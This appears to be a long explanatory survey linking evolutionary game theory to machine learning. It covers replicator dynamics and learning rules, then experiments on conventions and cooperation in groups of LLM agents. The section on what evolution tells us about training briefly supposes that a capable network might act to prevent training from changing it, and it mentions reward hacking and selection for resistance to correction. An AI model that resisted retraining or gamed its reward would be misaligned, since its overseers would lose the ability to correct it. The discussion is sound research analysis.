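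Suppose action A has a probability of 0.3 and gives a reward of 0.8, action B gives a reward of 0.5, and α is 0.1. If the learner takes A, A's probability rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. If it takes B, A's probability falls by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.015. The average change in A's probability is 0.3 × 0.056 − 0.7 × 0.015 = 0.0063. The average reward is 0.59, so the replicator equation gives the same change, 0.1 × 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.59) = 0.0063.

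However, no single step changes the probability by 0.0063. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that as the steps shrink, with α tending to zero and time measured in units of 1/α steps, the learner's path converges to the solution of the replicator equation over any fixed, finite stretch of time. Over 1/α steps, the average changes add up while the random deviations largely cancel. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) states the result for two Cross learners playing against each other, where each learner's rewards depend on the other's probabilities.

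The theorem covers only a finite time because a Cross learner can get stuck. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) points out that the learner's policy (its set of action probabilities) stops changing once one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. In the example, each use of B makes A less likely, so the learner never tries A in about 0.14 percent of runs. With a step size of 1, this rises to 51 percent. The replicator equation gives the correct average change for a single step in both cases, but it predicts that A always takes over. Large steps have much the same effect as a small population in the Moran process.

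### Exploration as a kind of mutation

Q-learning, a more widely used method, keeps trying every action. The learner stores an estimate vᵢ of each action's value. (The usual symbol is Q, which already stands for the table of copying errors here.) After a reward rᵢ, the estimate becomes (1 − α)vᵢ + αrᵢ. The learner then chooses its next action with the probabilities

xᵢ = e^(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(vⱼ/T)

This formula is the softmax function. The temperature T controls exploration. At a low temperature the learner nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate, and at a high temperature it chooses almost at random.

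By the softmax formula, ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) equals (vᵢ − vⱼ)/T. For small steps, each estimate changes at the rate α(rᵢ − vᵢ). Combining the two and rescaling time gives the equation in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023):

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) + Txᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ ln(xⱼ/xᵢ)

The first term is the replicator equation. The second pushes all actions towards equal probability, and *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) interprets it as mutation. With rewards of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for the other action, the probability of A settles at 95 percent instead of 100 at a temperature of 0.1, and at only 57 percent at a temperature of 1. A learner that starts out choosing A almost every time therefore gets worse. At the lower temperature, its average reward falls from 0.80 to about 0.79, just as copying errors lowered average fitness in a population that started with only A's.

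The comparison with mutation is loose. *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning* (2009) notes that the second term has no direct analogue in population biology. When a fixed fraction of B's offspring turn into A's, A's appear even in a population that had none. In the Q-learning equation, an action with zero probability would stay there, although the softmax never makes a probability exactly zero.

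Garrido-Merchán adds that the equation is the exact limit only for a variant of Q-learning that updates all its estimates at once. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action it took, so its estimates for rarely used actions lag behind, and the equation only approximates its behaviour.

### Why ordinary policy gradients are different

Much of deep reinforcement learning uses policy gradients, which adjust a network's weights in the direction that raises expected reward. The network gives each action a score yᵢ, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If each score rose at a rate equal to its action's reward, the probabilities would follow the replicator equation exactly. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that policy gradients change the scores at a different rate:

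dyᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

Subtracting ū makes no difference because the softmax depends only on differences between scores, but the extra factor xᵢ makes the scores of rare actions change slowly. With two actions, this factor multiplies the replicator equation's rate of change by 2x(1 − x), where x is the probability of either action. In the example with rewards of 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of A takes about 15 units of time to rise from 1 to 50 percent under the replicator equation, and about 180 under the policy gradient.

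This slows a learner down when conditions change. Hennes and colleagues tested it in matching pennies, where one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails. The opponent played heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner also had a third action that always forfeited the round. The researchers measured regret, which is how much more the best single action would have earned than the learner did. The policy gradient's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. By the time the opponent switched, the policy gradient had made tails so improbable that the score for tails could recover only slowly. Regret stayed constant for Hedge, an algorithm that follows the replicator equation in discrete steps.

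Hennes and colleagues remove the extra factor by skipping the softmax when they calculate the gradient, which changes one line of code. Their algorithm, NeuRD, adapted faster than policy gradients in three small card games. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes another remedy, the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in the probabilities instead of the scores. Using the natural gradient gives exactly the replicator equation.

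The correction makes updates noisier when a learner sees only the reward of the action it took, because the learner must divide by that action's probability to estimate the update. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this division cancels the extra factor in ordinary policy gradients but remains in NeuRD. In NeuRD, an action with a probability of 1 percent therefore counts 100 times as much when the learner takes it.

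### Bayesian updating

Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence is its old probability times its likelihood, divided by the average likelihood across all competing hypotheses. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The replicator equation for separate generations has the same form, with population shares in place of probabilities and fitness in place of likelihood.

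Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a coin is biased and lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a 90 percent chance that it is fair. One head raises the probability that it is biased to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.45), or 11.8 percent, and 20 heads in a row raise it to 81 percent. Variant A in the running example has the same shares after 1 and 20 generations, because the likelihoods of heads, 0.6 and 0.5, are in the same 1.2 to 1 ratio as the variants' fitnesses.

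Marc Harper and Cosma Shalizi noticed this match independently in 2009. Harper's *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) treats Bayesian inference as a special case of the replicator equation. In the general equation, a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are, as it does for hawks and doves, whereas how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence does not depend on how probable its rivals are thought to be. According to *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026), Shalizi also insisted that although Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, many systems that follow the equation are not reasoning about anything.

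Mutation disrupts the simple match, because evidence doesn't turn one hypothesis into another. We can still include mutation if the truth may change between observations, for instance if someone sometimes swaps the coin. The table of mutation probabilities then becomes a table of swap probabilities.

In games, how fitness is defined can reverse the result. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) compares fitness defined as expected payoff with fitness defined as accumulated log-evidence, which is how a Bayesian scores hypotheses. The two versions behave alike in coordination and cyclic games. But where one strategy is better whatever the opponent does, the payoff version favours that strategy and the log-evidence version moves away from it.

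Some theorists doubt that describing evolution in Bayesian terms adds much. *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (2016) reports that Frank, whose derivation of the Price equation appeared earlier, dismissed the Bayesian wording for this reason. The paper calls this understandable, since renaming the terms doesn't produce a new theory, but argues that the wording would matter if evolution belonged to a wider class of processes that all perform inference.

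### Training a single network

Developers train most neural networks by gradient descent. They define a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. At each step, an algorithm calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The algorithm adjusts a single network rather than producing a population of variants and discarding the worse ones.

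Whitelam and co-authors nevertheless prove a link with evolution in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020). Their method mutates the weights of one network at random, then keeps or rejects the mutant with a probability that depends on its loss. A network with a single weight w shows why this resembles gradient descent. Let each mutation be a random number with mean zero and typical size σ. Suppose the method always accepts a mutation that lowers the loss, and accepts one that raises it by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ), where β sets how strict the method is. If mutations are small and the loss has slope L′, harmful mutations survive slightly less often than helpful ones, and the average change is

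E(Δw) ≈ −(βσ²/2)L′

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. With σ = 0.01, β = 10 and a slope of 1, the average change is −0.0005, while a typical mutation is 20 times larger. It takes about 400 mutations for the weight's average downhill movement to be as large as the random scatter. Whitelam and co-authors' correspondence is exact only as mutation size tends to zero, but they also found it in numerical tests with finite mutations.

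The result connects gradient descent with a very limited form of evolution, in which the population at any moment is one network and one mutant, and one of them disappears. Hawks and doves could not coexist under this rule, and two lineages could not compete for long.

Frank uses the Price equation to make a broader comparison. In *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015), he called a deeper unification of selection, inference and learning an open problem. He proposed one in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025). It divides any change in a system's parameters into four parts:

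change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force points towards better performance. The metric sets how far the system moves in each direction for a given force. The bias covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps.

Selection and gradient descent differ most in their metric. Suppose each network in a large population has one weight. The weights follow a bell curve with variance V, a network's fitness is e^(−L), and the loss L is nearly linear over the range of weights. One round of selection then changes the average weight by −VL′, whereas gradient descent with learning rate η changes a single network's weight by −ηL′. The population's variance acts as its learning rate. With V = 0.04 and L′ = 0.5, selection lowers the average weight by 0.02. If all the networks are identical, V is zero and selection changes nothing, but gradient descent can still change a single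 network's weight because the developer chooses η.

Frank's scheme is useful for comparing algorithms. But the Price equation holds for any change, so fitting gradient descent into it can't show that trained networks share any particular property of evolved animals.

| Process | Population | Fitness | Heredity | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross learning | Probabilities of one learner's actions | Reward | The learner carries its probabilities forward | Theorem, for vanishing steps over a finite time |
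| Q-learning with softmax | Probabilities of one learner's actions | Reward, plus a bonus for rare actions | The learner carries its estimates forward | Theorem if all estimates update together, otherwise an approximation |
| Softmax policy gradient | Probabilities of one learner's actions | Reward, but rare actions respond slowly | The network carries its weights forward | Analogy, unless the natural gradient replaces the ordinary one |
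| Bayesian updating | Probabilities of hypotheses | How probable each hypothesis made the evidence | Hypotheses stay the same | Identity, when fitness doesn't depend on shares |
| Mutation and acceptance | One network and one mutant | Chance of being kept | The mutant copies the weights with small changes | Theorem linking it to gradient descent, for vanishing mutations |
| Gradient descent | A single network | None, since nothing competes | The network carries its weights forward | Analogy: without variation there is no selection |

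### When the match breaks down

Large steps can change the outcome even without randomness. In rock-paper-scissors, the replicator equation moves the three probabilities around a closed loop, keeping their product constant. Garrido-Merchán ran two copies of Hedge against each other with a step size of 0.1, starting fairly close to equal probabilities. After 2,000 steps, their distance from equal probabilities, on a standard measure, had grown from 0.036 to 1.20, and one player's probability of choosing rock had fallen from 40 to 14 percent. This happens because each step follows the loop's direction in a straight line, so it lands slightly outside the loop.

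In the same game, if the opponent's strategy is fixed, each action's expected reward is constant and the learner converges on the best one. When both players learn, the rewards change with every step, and their strategies may cycle forever. If both start with the same probabilities and follow the replicator equation, their average reward is zero throughout. A developer who watched only the reward would conclude that learning had finished, although both strategies were still changing. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) notes that most of these results are also restricted to one-shot games, in which actions earn rewards but don't change the situation the players face next.

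The match with selection is also only approximate for neural networks, because they use the same weights for many situations, whereas the theorems assume a separate set of probabilities for each. Suppose a network meets one situation 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time. Action A earns 0.3 more than action B in the first situation and 0.5 less in the second. Separate learners would choose A in the first and B in the second. A network too simple to tell the situations apart gains 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.22 on average from choosing A, so it learns A for both. Genes that influence several traits at once have a similar effect. Larger networks can tell the situations apart, but training in one may still change behaviour in the other.

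Even when the replicator equation holds exactly, it may predict little, because it can approximate essentially any smooth process. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) proves that for any such process, margin of error and length of time, there is a table of payoffs for which the replicator equation, after a smooth change of coordinates, stays within that margin of the process for that long.

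The proof approximates the process with polynomials and turns these into a generalised form of the Lotka-Volterra equations from ecology. Adding variables converts that form into the ordinary Lotka-Volterra equations. A known mapping translates these into the replicator equation, with one more type than there were species.

As an example, Andrade and colleagues build a game with 11 strategies that reproduces the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of chaotic weather. Tiny differences in the starting point grow until prediction is impossible. The learner's average regret still tends to zero, so by that standard it is learning well. The theorem implies that the replicator equation alone, without the payoffs, can't give a general forecast of how learning will end. It doesn't show that ordinary games are chaotic, because the payoffs in this game were designed to produce chaos.

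### Deriving fitness from learning rules

In the examples so far, someone specified the fitnesses or rewards in advance. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (Jung, Asnacios and colleagues, 2026) instead derives fitness from the rules that individual agents follow. The agents could be simple microrobots. Each has a policy, here one or more numbers that control how it moves, and a memory that averages its recent behaviour. It calculates its reward from this memory. When two agents meet, one copies the other's policy and memory, and the agent with the higher reward is more likely to be copied. Policies also mutate at random.

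When agents with rewards Rᵢ and Rⱼ meet, the first is the teacher with probability

½(1 + tanh[a(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)])

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a sets how sharply agents respond to differences in reward. The probability that i teaches j, minus the probability that j teaches i, is tanh[a(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)]. If a is small, this is close to a(Rᵢ − Rⱼ). Averaging over all the partners that agents with policy i might meet gives a rate of change proportional to

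xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ a(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) = axᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄)

which is the replicator equation again. Jung and colleagues' full version allows policies to vary continuously and adds a term for mutation. The population here consists of separate agents, and heredity is literal copying, so this case is closer to biology than a single learner's action probabilities are.

The approximation requires weak responses. When a = 0.5, an agent with a reward of 0.8 teaches an agent with a reward of 0.5 in 57 percent of their meetings. When a = 10, it does so in 99.8 percent, and a higher reward would give it almost no further advantage. Jung and colleagues note that many robot experiments are close to the second case.

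The fitness that emerges can differ from the reward the designer wrote. In one of their models, a constant force of 1 pulls on each agent. The policy is the agent's mobility b, so its average speed is also b. The designer wants a speed of 2 and sets the reward to minus the squared difference between the remembered speed and 2. But memory is noisy, and its variance is kb, where k depends on the temperature and on how quickly the memory fades. If agents copy each other slowly enough, the average reward for a policy is

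R̄(b) = −(b − 2)² − kb

This is highest at b = 2 − k/2. With k = 0.1, the agents settle at a speed of about 1.95. They fall short of the target because slower agents have steadier memories and so more reliable rewards. Simulations with 2,000 agents agreed closely with the theory. Faster copying increased the shortfall, but it had no effect when students kept their own memories and copied only the policy.

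The average policy in this theory changes in proportion to the covariance of policy and effective reward, which is the selection term of the Price equation. If all agents had the same policy, they could learn nothing from each other, so mutation is needed to maintain variety. The theory leaves out collisions between agents and correlations between neighbours, and the agents never learn from their own trial and error. It is also simpler than evolutionary game theory in that the fitness it derives doesn't depend on how common each policy is.

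### What evolution can tell us about training

Results about the replicator equation apply directly to a learner that follows it closely. An action that always earns less than some alternative will eventually become rare. In games of pure conflict, the players' strategies may cycle indefinitely, though their average over time can still settle down. These conclusions hold only if the learner takes small steps and keeps separate probabilities for each situation.

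In a Cross learner, actions spread because of their reward. Making the learner harder to switch off would not help an action spread unless it also affected the reward. The mathematics therefore does not imply that training makes a network selfish or gives it an urge to survive. A capable network might still work out how training would change it and act to prevent the change, but none of these equations has a term for such foresight.

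Jung and colleagues' model does support a more modest worry, that the way a process measures success can lead it to favour something its designer did not intend. Reward hacking is the same weakness in reinforcement learning, and it can be explained without appealing to survival.

Hendrycks's argument about selfish systems depends on selection between systems, which begins when developers train several networks and keep only some. Suppose a developer trains ten networks, raising their average test score from 50 to 70, then discards all but the best, which scored 73. Training added 20 points through transmission, and keeping only the best added 3 through selection. Whether this selection also favours resistance to correction depends on how resistance and usefulness are linked, which can't be inferred from the similarity between learning and selection.

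## Do groups of language-model agents behave as the models predict?

A language model's answers depend on the text it has just read. When agents built on such models exchange messages, one agent's choice can therefore influence another's, and a habit can spread through the group without any change to the models' weights. Researchers have studied this in controlled experiments, mostly with games that already have an evolutionary theory. The theory has predicted some features of how groups reach agreement, but it has been much worse at predicting which answer they agree on or whether they will cooperate.

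### Agreement by chance

In the simplest experiments, agents have to name something and no name is better than another. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, models a group of N agents that each start with equal probabilities of choosing any of K labels. At each step, a random speaker picks a label according to its probabilities and sends it to a random listener. The listener then follows Cross's learning rule, with a reward of 1 for whichever label arrives, so its probabilities move a fraction α of the way towards certainty in that label.

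Suppose the labels are Dog and Cat and α is 0.5. If the first message happens to be Cat, the listener's probability of choosing Cat rises from 50 to 75 percent, so the listener becomes more likely to pass on Cat than Dog. If speakers could send their exact probabilities instead of one label, equal beliefs would stay equal. The replicator equation also predicts no change, since neither label is fitter. Tanaka calls the process memetic drift because chance alone determines which label spreads, as in genetic drift.

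Tanaka measures agreement by U = Σₖ x̄ₖ², where x̄ₖ is the average probability of label k across the group. U is 1/K when all labels are equally likely and 1 when everyone always uses the same one. The first message is as likely to favour one label as another, so the expected change in each x̄ₖ is zero. But U adds up squares, so a shift towards any label raises it. Its expected increase is

E(ΔU) = (α²/N²)(1 − 1/K)

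As the group comes to agree, speakers become more predictable and the increase slows. If the agents' beliefs stay similar, U reaches a level U* after about

t = (N²/α²) ln[(1 − 1/K)/(1 − U*)]

messages. Doubling the group therefore quadruples the number of messages. If each message contains m labels, drawn independently, some of the chance averages out and agreement takes m times as many messages.

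Tanaka tested these predictions with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents chose among three invented five-letter labels, saw the last ten labels they had received, and earned no reward. Tanaka ran each model five times at each of nine group sizes N, from 2 to 32. The early rise in U shrank roughly as 1/N², and the number of messages needed for consensus grew roughly as N². In groups of four GPT-4o agents that sent m labels per message, with m up to four, the early rise shrank roughly as 1/m. The theory predicted these patterns in advance. It did not predict the speed, because Tanaka fitted α to the data, using one value for all group sizes.

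The consensus times are weaker evidence than the early changes. According to the formula, a group of 32 would need about 61 rounds of N messages to reach U = 0.9 even if listeners copied every label (α = 1), but the runs stopped after 30 rounds. Tanaka averaged only the runs that ended in consensus. This excluded any slow runs, which would make large groups look faster than they are.

### When a slight preference decides

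Now suppose that speakers lean slightly towards one of two labels, which multiplies its odds by eʰ. The chance that the whole group settles on this label is about

1/(1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = mNh/α

With h = 0.01, a speaker who would otherwise choose the label 50 percent of the time chooses it 50.25 percent of the time. The table uses h = 0.01, α = 0.5 and one label per message.

| Agents | Γ | Chance that the favoured label wins |
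|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.16 | 54% |
| 50 | 1 | 73% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% |
| 800 | 16 | Over 99.99% |

Chance matters most in groups much smaller than α/(mh), which is 50 agents here, and the preference matters most in much larger groups. Tanaka saw this change in GPT-4o agents that chose between Dog and Cat. The winner varied from run to run with 8 agents, but Cat won consistently with 800. Developers who test only 8 agents could miss a preference that decides nearly every outcome in a large deployment.

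A group of agents may agree unanimously without having reasoned its way to the answer. *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, a later version of the work, also tests the theory on a choice between municipal budget plans labelled with neutral codes. If a city asked eight agents to choose between two equally defensible budgets, it might get a unanimous recommendation that began as one agent's guess.

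### Conventions that no single agent prefers

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, rewarded agents for agreeing. Two random agents each picked a letter at the same time, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five rounds, and the prompt did not mention that they belonged to a group. The researchers ran groups of 24 agents on four language models, up to 40 times each, with ten letters to choose from. Groups on every model settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for all but the oldest model, Llama 2. Successful matches rose along the curve predicted by the naming game, a standard theoretical model in which agents collect names and discard all but one after a match.

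Groups of up to 200 agents needed about as many rounds as small ones, whereas Tanaka's formula predicts that the number should grow in proportion to N. The difference may arise because the agents respond so consistently to matches and mismatches. In one set of tests, an agent repeated its letter 99.4 percent of the time after a match and switched 97.3 percent of the time after a mismatch. In an extension of Tanaka's model where speakers exaggerate whatever preference they have, a small majority grows at a rate that doesn't depend on group size. However, *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found a limit in other experiments, where agents could agree on an arbitrary choice between two options only below a critical group size, which depends on the language model.

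The naming game predicts that equally good names are equally likely to win, but groups of language-model agents did not behave this way. When the only names available were the letters Q and M, single agents with empty memories showed no statistically significant preference, but most groups settled on M. The last two columns of the table below show how many agents had to insist on the other letter to overturn an established convention.

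| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The evidence for Claude is weak, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8 percent of the time. The evidence for the two newer Llama models is overwhelming, and a slight initial preference can't explain their results. By Tanaka's formula, Llama 3.1's initial preference of 50.8 percent for M would make M win about 68 percent of the time in a group of 24 agents that simply copied one another. Llama 3 agents slightly preferred Q at first, yet M won every time.

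Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how agents respond to their memories. A Llama 3.1 agent that has had two mismatches, playing M and then Q, chooses M next 84.8 percent of the time. If it played Q and then M in those mismatches, it chooses Q only 45.1 percent of the time. The overall share of M goes from 50.8 percent in the first interaction to 48.7 in the second and 56.3 in the third, so a forecast based on the second interaction would have predicted the wrong winner. To predict the convention, a researcher would have to measure the model's response to each likely memory and then simulate the group. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, a 2026 study of agents on small networks, checked its letters for bias using 2,000 prompts without memory. This tests only first choices and would not reveal a preference that appears only after two mismatches.

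### How many agents does it take to overturn a convention?

We can work out the replicator equation's prediction from the payoffs in the prompt. Suppose a fraction c of the group always plays a new letter and everyone else plays the old one. An agent that keeps the old letter averages 100(1 − c) − 50c points per round, and one that switches averages 100c − 50(1 − c). The two are equal at c = 0.5, so the others should switch only if the committed agents make up more than half of the group, whichever language model is used and whichever letter is new.

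The actual thresholds ranged from zero to two thirds of the group. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, while Llama 2 groups gave up M only when 16 of the 24 agents insisted on Q. Theories in which agents have a memory predict a threshold between 10 and 40 percent, and an experiment with people found about 25 percent. Claude's 21 percent is close to the human figure, but the Llama results show that it is unsafe to apply that figure to agents in general. The Llama 3 figures are also hard to compare with the others, because they come from larger groups with shorter memories and from three runs per experiment instead of ten.

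The theory correctly predicted that tipping points exist, but not where they lie. This matters for security because one compromised agent among 48 was enough to overturn Llama 3's weaker convention, and nobody could have inferred that from the rules of the game.

### Do the models already know the game?

Language models are trained on text that includes a great deal of game theory. Barrie and Törnberg argued in 2025 that the agents may have recognised a coordination game and reproduced the outcome described in their training data. When Barrie and Törnberg showed a model the prompt, its response identified the game, recommended repeating any choice that succeeded, and predicted rapid agreement.

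The researchers answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). They asked several models, five times each, whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. Following the advice to stick with a successful choice would also prevent agreement in a group, because different pairs would get stuck on different letters. Agents reciting a known ending would not abandon an established convention when a minority pushed for another.

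This is a convincing defence against the claim that the models recited the outcome. It doesn't show why the agents tend to repeat a choice after a match and switch after a mismatch, and the reply accepts that the tendency to repeat might come from a model's prior knowledge. A population model needs only the habits, not their origin, but the origin affects whether the results transfer to other tasks. An agent that switches in a game with points and two letters may not switch when it disagrees with a colleague about how to file an invoice. The original experiments still found biased agreement when the prompt was rewritten in two ways and when random strings replaced the letters, but every version described a game.

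The same researchers consider coordination games relatively safe from this problem, because game theory gives no reason to prefer either of two equal letters. Cooperation games are more vulnerable to it, since textbooks recommend particular strategies for them.

### Passing strategies to the next generation

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied whether agents would learn to be generous. Twelve agents started with 10 units of a resource each. In each of 12 rounds, they met in pairs, and one agent could give some of its units to the other, who received twice that number. No pair met twice, but donors could see what the recipient had given in its previous turn as a donor, and some of what earlier partners had given. The six richest agents survived. Six new agents received the survivors' strategies and scores, with instructions to modify this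 advice into their own strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

Donations rose in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average wealth fell in all five runs with GPT-4o and showed no lasting rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash. When donors could also spend units to destroy a recipient's units, Claude groups became richer on average, but Gemini groups became poorer because they punished in 14 percent of encounters.

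In evolutionary theory, a strategy of helping only those with a good reputation can resist freeloaders in this game if qb > c, where q is the chance of knowing a recipient's reputation, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the donor. The benefit here was twice the cost, so q had to exceed one half, and donors had some information in every round except the first. Cooperation was therefore possible for all three models, but the condition did not predict which models would cooperate or explain why two Claude runs failed.

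Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs a minimum level of generosity at the start. First-generation donations averaged 44 and 47 percent in the two Claude runs that failed, and 50, 53 and 54 percent in the three that succeeded. With only five runs, the two failures would have the two lowest starting averages one time in ten even if starting generosity had no effect.

It is also unclear whether selection caused the increase. Suppose the average donation in one generation is 40 percent, the six survivors average 42 percent, and the six newcomers average 50 percent. The next generation then averages 46 percent. In the Price equation, selection accounts for 2 points of the increase. Transmission accounts for the other 4, because the newcomers are half of the population and donate 8 points more than the survivors whose advice they received. If the researchers had picked the survivors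 at random, transmission would still have raised donations to 44 percent on average.

Something like this may have happened. In the best run of each model, Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. They say that ruling out such a bias would need a further experiment. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* found that text tends to move towards certain typical forms as models rewrite it in turn, even though nobody selects among the versions. This tendency was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended, and "modify this advice" is a fairly open instruction.

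*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds the missing control, a neutral condition that shows how strategies change without selection. Its agents also aren't told the rules of the market. Vallinder and Hughes had told their agents that the best-performing half would survive, so those agents could have worked out a good strategy without evolution.

### Selection among written strategies

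In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis and co-authors had language models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They then turned the strategies into computer programs that competed in a Moran process, which copies successful strategies more often. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the result as a bias towards cooperation, whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the strategies. Claude was worse than GPT-4o at writing effective aggressive strategies.

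This experiment can't test the Moran process, because the researchers used that process to select among the programs. Once the programs exist, their payoffs and the copying rule determine the odds of each outcome. It instead measures what kinds of strategy a model writes, and how well its aggressive programs do against its cooperative ones. A model that is bad at writing aggressive strategies will produce cooperative populations under almost any rule that rewards success.

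Studies of newer language models have given mixed results. The 2026 follow-up covered models from several companies and again found a cooperative bias in populations of 12. But *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), by Willis, Zhao and colleagues, found that selfish strategies came to dominate large groups. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and ran each setting 100 times. The agents played three games: paying into a common fund, averting a shared disaster and using a limited resource. In groups of four, cooperation partly recovered in the common-fund and limited-resource games but not in the disaster game.

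Differences in group size could explain much of the conflict. Suppose a common fund doubles every payment and divides the total equally. A member of a group of four gets back half of its own payment, while a member of a group of 100 gets back 2 percent. Small groups also differ more from one another by chance. If half of all agents cooperate, the share of cooperators typically varies by about 25 percentage points between random groups of four, but by about 5 between random groups of 100. Agents in the most cooperative small groups can therefore earn enough for others to copy them. Evolutionary theory predicted both effects long before language models existed.

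The size of the whole population also matters, because chance overrides a small fitness advantage more often in a small Moran population than in a large one. A cooperative result among 12 agents may therefore be better evidence of the strategies a model tends to write than of what selection would do among hundreds of agents.

### Tournaments against classic strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros entered language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments against well-known strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven tournaments and almost 32,000 decisions, each with the model's written reasons. Four tournaments tested each combination of basic or advanced models and a 10 or 25 percent chance that the game would end after each round. A fifth raised that chance to 75 percent, and a sixth added a player that acted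 at random in every phase, as a kind of mutation.

The chance that the game ends matters because defectors gain immediately but lose later. In the usual game, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the other player first defects, and then defects forever.

| Chance that the game ends after each round | Expected total from always cooperating | Expected total from always defecting |
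|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

Theory therefore predicts that cooperation can survive in the first two cases but not in the third. A language model that adjusted in this way might have calculated the payoffs or repeated the textbook lesson that short games favour defection. Changing the payoffs would help distinguish these explanations. If the payoff for mutual defection were 2.5 instead of 1, defecting would earn 12.5 in the 25 percent game and cooperating would still earn 12. A model that calculates should defect there but still cooperate in the 10 percent game, where cooperating earns 30 and defecting 27.5. A model that repeats the textbook lesson would probably cooperate in both.

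These tournaments also put several companies' models in the same population, which matters because deployed agents will interact with agents built on other models. The experiments by Flint Ashery et al. and by Vallinder and Hughes used only one model per group. Averaging their results can't predict how a mixed group will behave, because a generous Claude agent might give less, or lose more, among GPT-4o agents than among other Claude agents.

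### Who gets copied outside the laboratory?

In the generational experiments, the researchers set the rule for which strategies got copied. Vallinder and Hughes kept the richest half of the agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues assumed that users see how well their peers' agents do and imitate the successful ones. They acknowledge that this leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching, and anything else users want besides a high payoff.

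These omissions could change the outcome as well as the speed. Suppose selfish agents earn their users 5 percent more than cooperative ones. If only a tenth of users, chosen at random each month, compare results, selfish agents still take over, but they spread about a tenth as fast as they would if everyone compared. If every user compares results but nobody switches for a gain of less than 10 percent, selfish agents don't spread.

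Users may also be unable to tell which agents are successful. Every player in a donor game ends with a score, but a purchasing agent that treats suppliers badly may save money this year and lose the suppliers next year. Its strategy spreads if users decide which agents to copy from this year's savings, but it may not if they wait for two years of accounts.

To find out which copying rule applies to real agents, researchers would need records of whose instructions people reuse, what they change, and which results they could see when they chose. A firm with hundreds of agents could collect these records from its own staff. It could also give some teams randomly chosen instructions instead of the most successful ones, which would provide the neutral comparison that the donor game lacked.

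## What do evolutionary games about developers, users and regulators show?

Imitation is also the basis of models with populations of AI firms, users and regulators. Firms copy more successful firms and users copy more successful users, so selection works through imitation rather than reproduction, and a strategy's fitness is its average payoff. Researchers use these models to work out when firms would develop AI safely if each did whatever had worked best for others, and which rules would change the outcome.

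### A race between AI developers

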